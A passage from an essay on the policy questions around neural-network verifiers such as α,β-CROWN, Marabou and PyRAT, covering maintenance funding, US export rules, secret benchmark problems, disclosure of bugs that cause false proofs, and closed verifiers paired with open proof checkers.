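Keeping the tool closed would not solve this problem, because a company can make the same claim with a closed tool, and outsiders would find it harder to check. It helps to publish the exact property, plant equations, starting set, and tool version along with the verdict. For the ACAS Xu property about an intruder straight ahead, readers could then see that the proof covers less than a second of flight.

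### Paying for maintenance

Software needs upkeep, but research grants usually pay for new ideas. DNNV, for example, requires a version of Python older than 3.10, according to its installation guide, and Python's developers stopped supporting the last such version in October 2025. Even α,β-CROWN, the most successful open verifier, has a student as one of its two team leaders, who may leave the project after graduating.

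Licence fees could pay for permanent staff, which may be part of the reason PyRAT is closed, but there is little evidence that this works. CEA-List names industrial users without saying whether their payments help maintain the tool. Companies can also contribute in other ways. MathWorks and the company SafeIntelligence paid for the computing time of the 2026 competition, and MathWorks now has a commercial interest in α,β-CROWN continuing to work. Developers can also sell support for an open tool, or offer it under two licences, one for open projects and one for companies that want to keep their changes private.

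### What US export rules allow

Publishing a general-purpose verifier is normally legal under US export law. The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian and dual-use products but exclude most public software. The software must be unclassified and available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough. The main exception is certain encryption software, which verifiers do not normally contain.

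Under the rule, restricting who can download a tool creates more legal work than publishing it fully. A verifier on GitHub under a BSD licence meets the condition, but a tool that only approved academics may download does not, because its users may not pass it on freely. A US developer who restricted access out of caution would have to check whether the software needs an export licence for each destination, although most ordinary software needs none for most countries.

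The exclusion covers the software but not every use of it. Americans may need a licence to help certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, even if they use only public tools. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations separately cover weapons and related technical data. A developer who adapts a verifier to a particular missile, for instance, cannot assume that posting the result online is allowed.

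These rules determine what developers may publish, but not whether they should. The exclusion for public software does not establish that such software is harmless.

### Hidden test problems

Developers can publish a verifier while someone else keeps the test problems secret. Zhou and colleagues designed their benchmark so that its counterexamples can be kept from tool developers. A developer who knows the tests could, deliberately or not, adjust a verifier until it passes them. Teams already adjust their settings to public benchmarks. For instance, the 17 options in the MathWorks example follow a file that the α,β-CROWN team wrote for ACAS Xu.

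A small hidden test set can miss rare bugs. Suppose a bug causes a false proof on one in every hundred problems whose property is false. If the hidden problems resemble those in practice, a set of 206 such problems would expose the bug with probability 1 - 0.99²⁰⁶, or about 87 percent. If the bug affects only one in ten thousand, the probability falls to 2 percent. The problems also need to be varied. The bug in auto_LiRPA appeared only in networks with average-pooling layers, so a thousand tests on other networks would have missed it.

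Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the problems for mistakes, such as wrong labels. The best arrangement is probably to publish the method for generating problems and keep only the current year's problems secret. The organizers could generate new ones after the teams have submitted their tools, and release them with the results. Zhou and colleagues' training method could supply such problems, as could the translation of random 3-SAT formulas that Manino uses. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore scoring tools against answers known in advance, which would fit this approach.

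### Reporting bugs privately first

In computer security, people who discover a vulnerability often tell the developer first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. Zhou and colleagues similarly gave their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, and a fix was available by the time their paper described the bug.

A short delay makes sense for verifiers too, but a long one would do more harm than good. A bug that produces false proofs is of little use to an attacker who cannot also supply or choose the network. Meanwhile, engineers may be relying on invalid proofs, and they won't know to rerun them until they learn about the bug. In an open project, the fix reveals the bug to anyone who reads the changed code, so the announcement should come with the fix. It should also list the affected versions and types of network so that users, including those of other tools that share the library,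 can check their results.

Publishing counterexamples for systems in service requires more caution. Someone who finds a state from which a deployed controller causes a crash should tell the manufacturer and the regulator before publishing it, and the delay should depend on how long the repair takes. The verifier itself can still be released. The near collisions that Bak and Tran found posed no such problem because they involved an early prototype.

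### Closed verifiers with open checkers

A developer could also keep a verifier closed and have it produce proofs that anyone can check with an open-source program. Users would then not have to trust the hidden code. The checker needs only the finished proof, so the developer could keep secret the search methods that determine how quickly the verifier finds one.

Some verifiers already produce proofs that a separate program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for Marabou's proof records and published its source code. They expect it to strengthen the guarantees and make it easier for interactive theorem provers to use network verifiers, as many already do with SMT solvers. For some of its proofs, the alabsystems verifier *ny* writes certificates in exact fractions that an external program can check.

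Both verifiers have public code, so we can't tell from them whether a company with a closed tool would accept the arrangement. The arrangement also has technical limits. Marabou's proof records rely on contradictions between linear conditions, so they would not cover the quadratic problems suspected of causing its false proofs on vision transformers. *ny* writes certificates for only some proofs, and the size of proof records is still an obstacle.

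Opening only the checker would solve the problem of trust, but a small company would still have to pay for the closed verifier, and researchers could not improve the verifier or find out why it fails on a particular network. The verifier's licence should at least allow users to publish test results, which some commercial software licences forbid. Anyone running the checker also needs the network's weights, because the proof is about that specific network. A manufacturer that wants to keep its policy secret could let a regulator run the checker confidentially, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.
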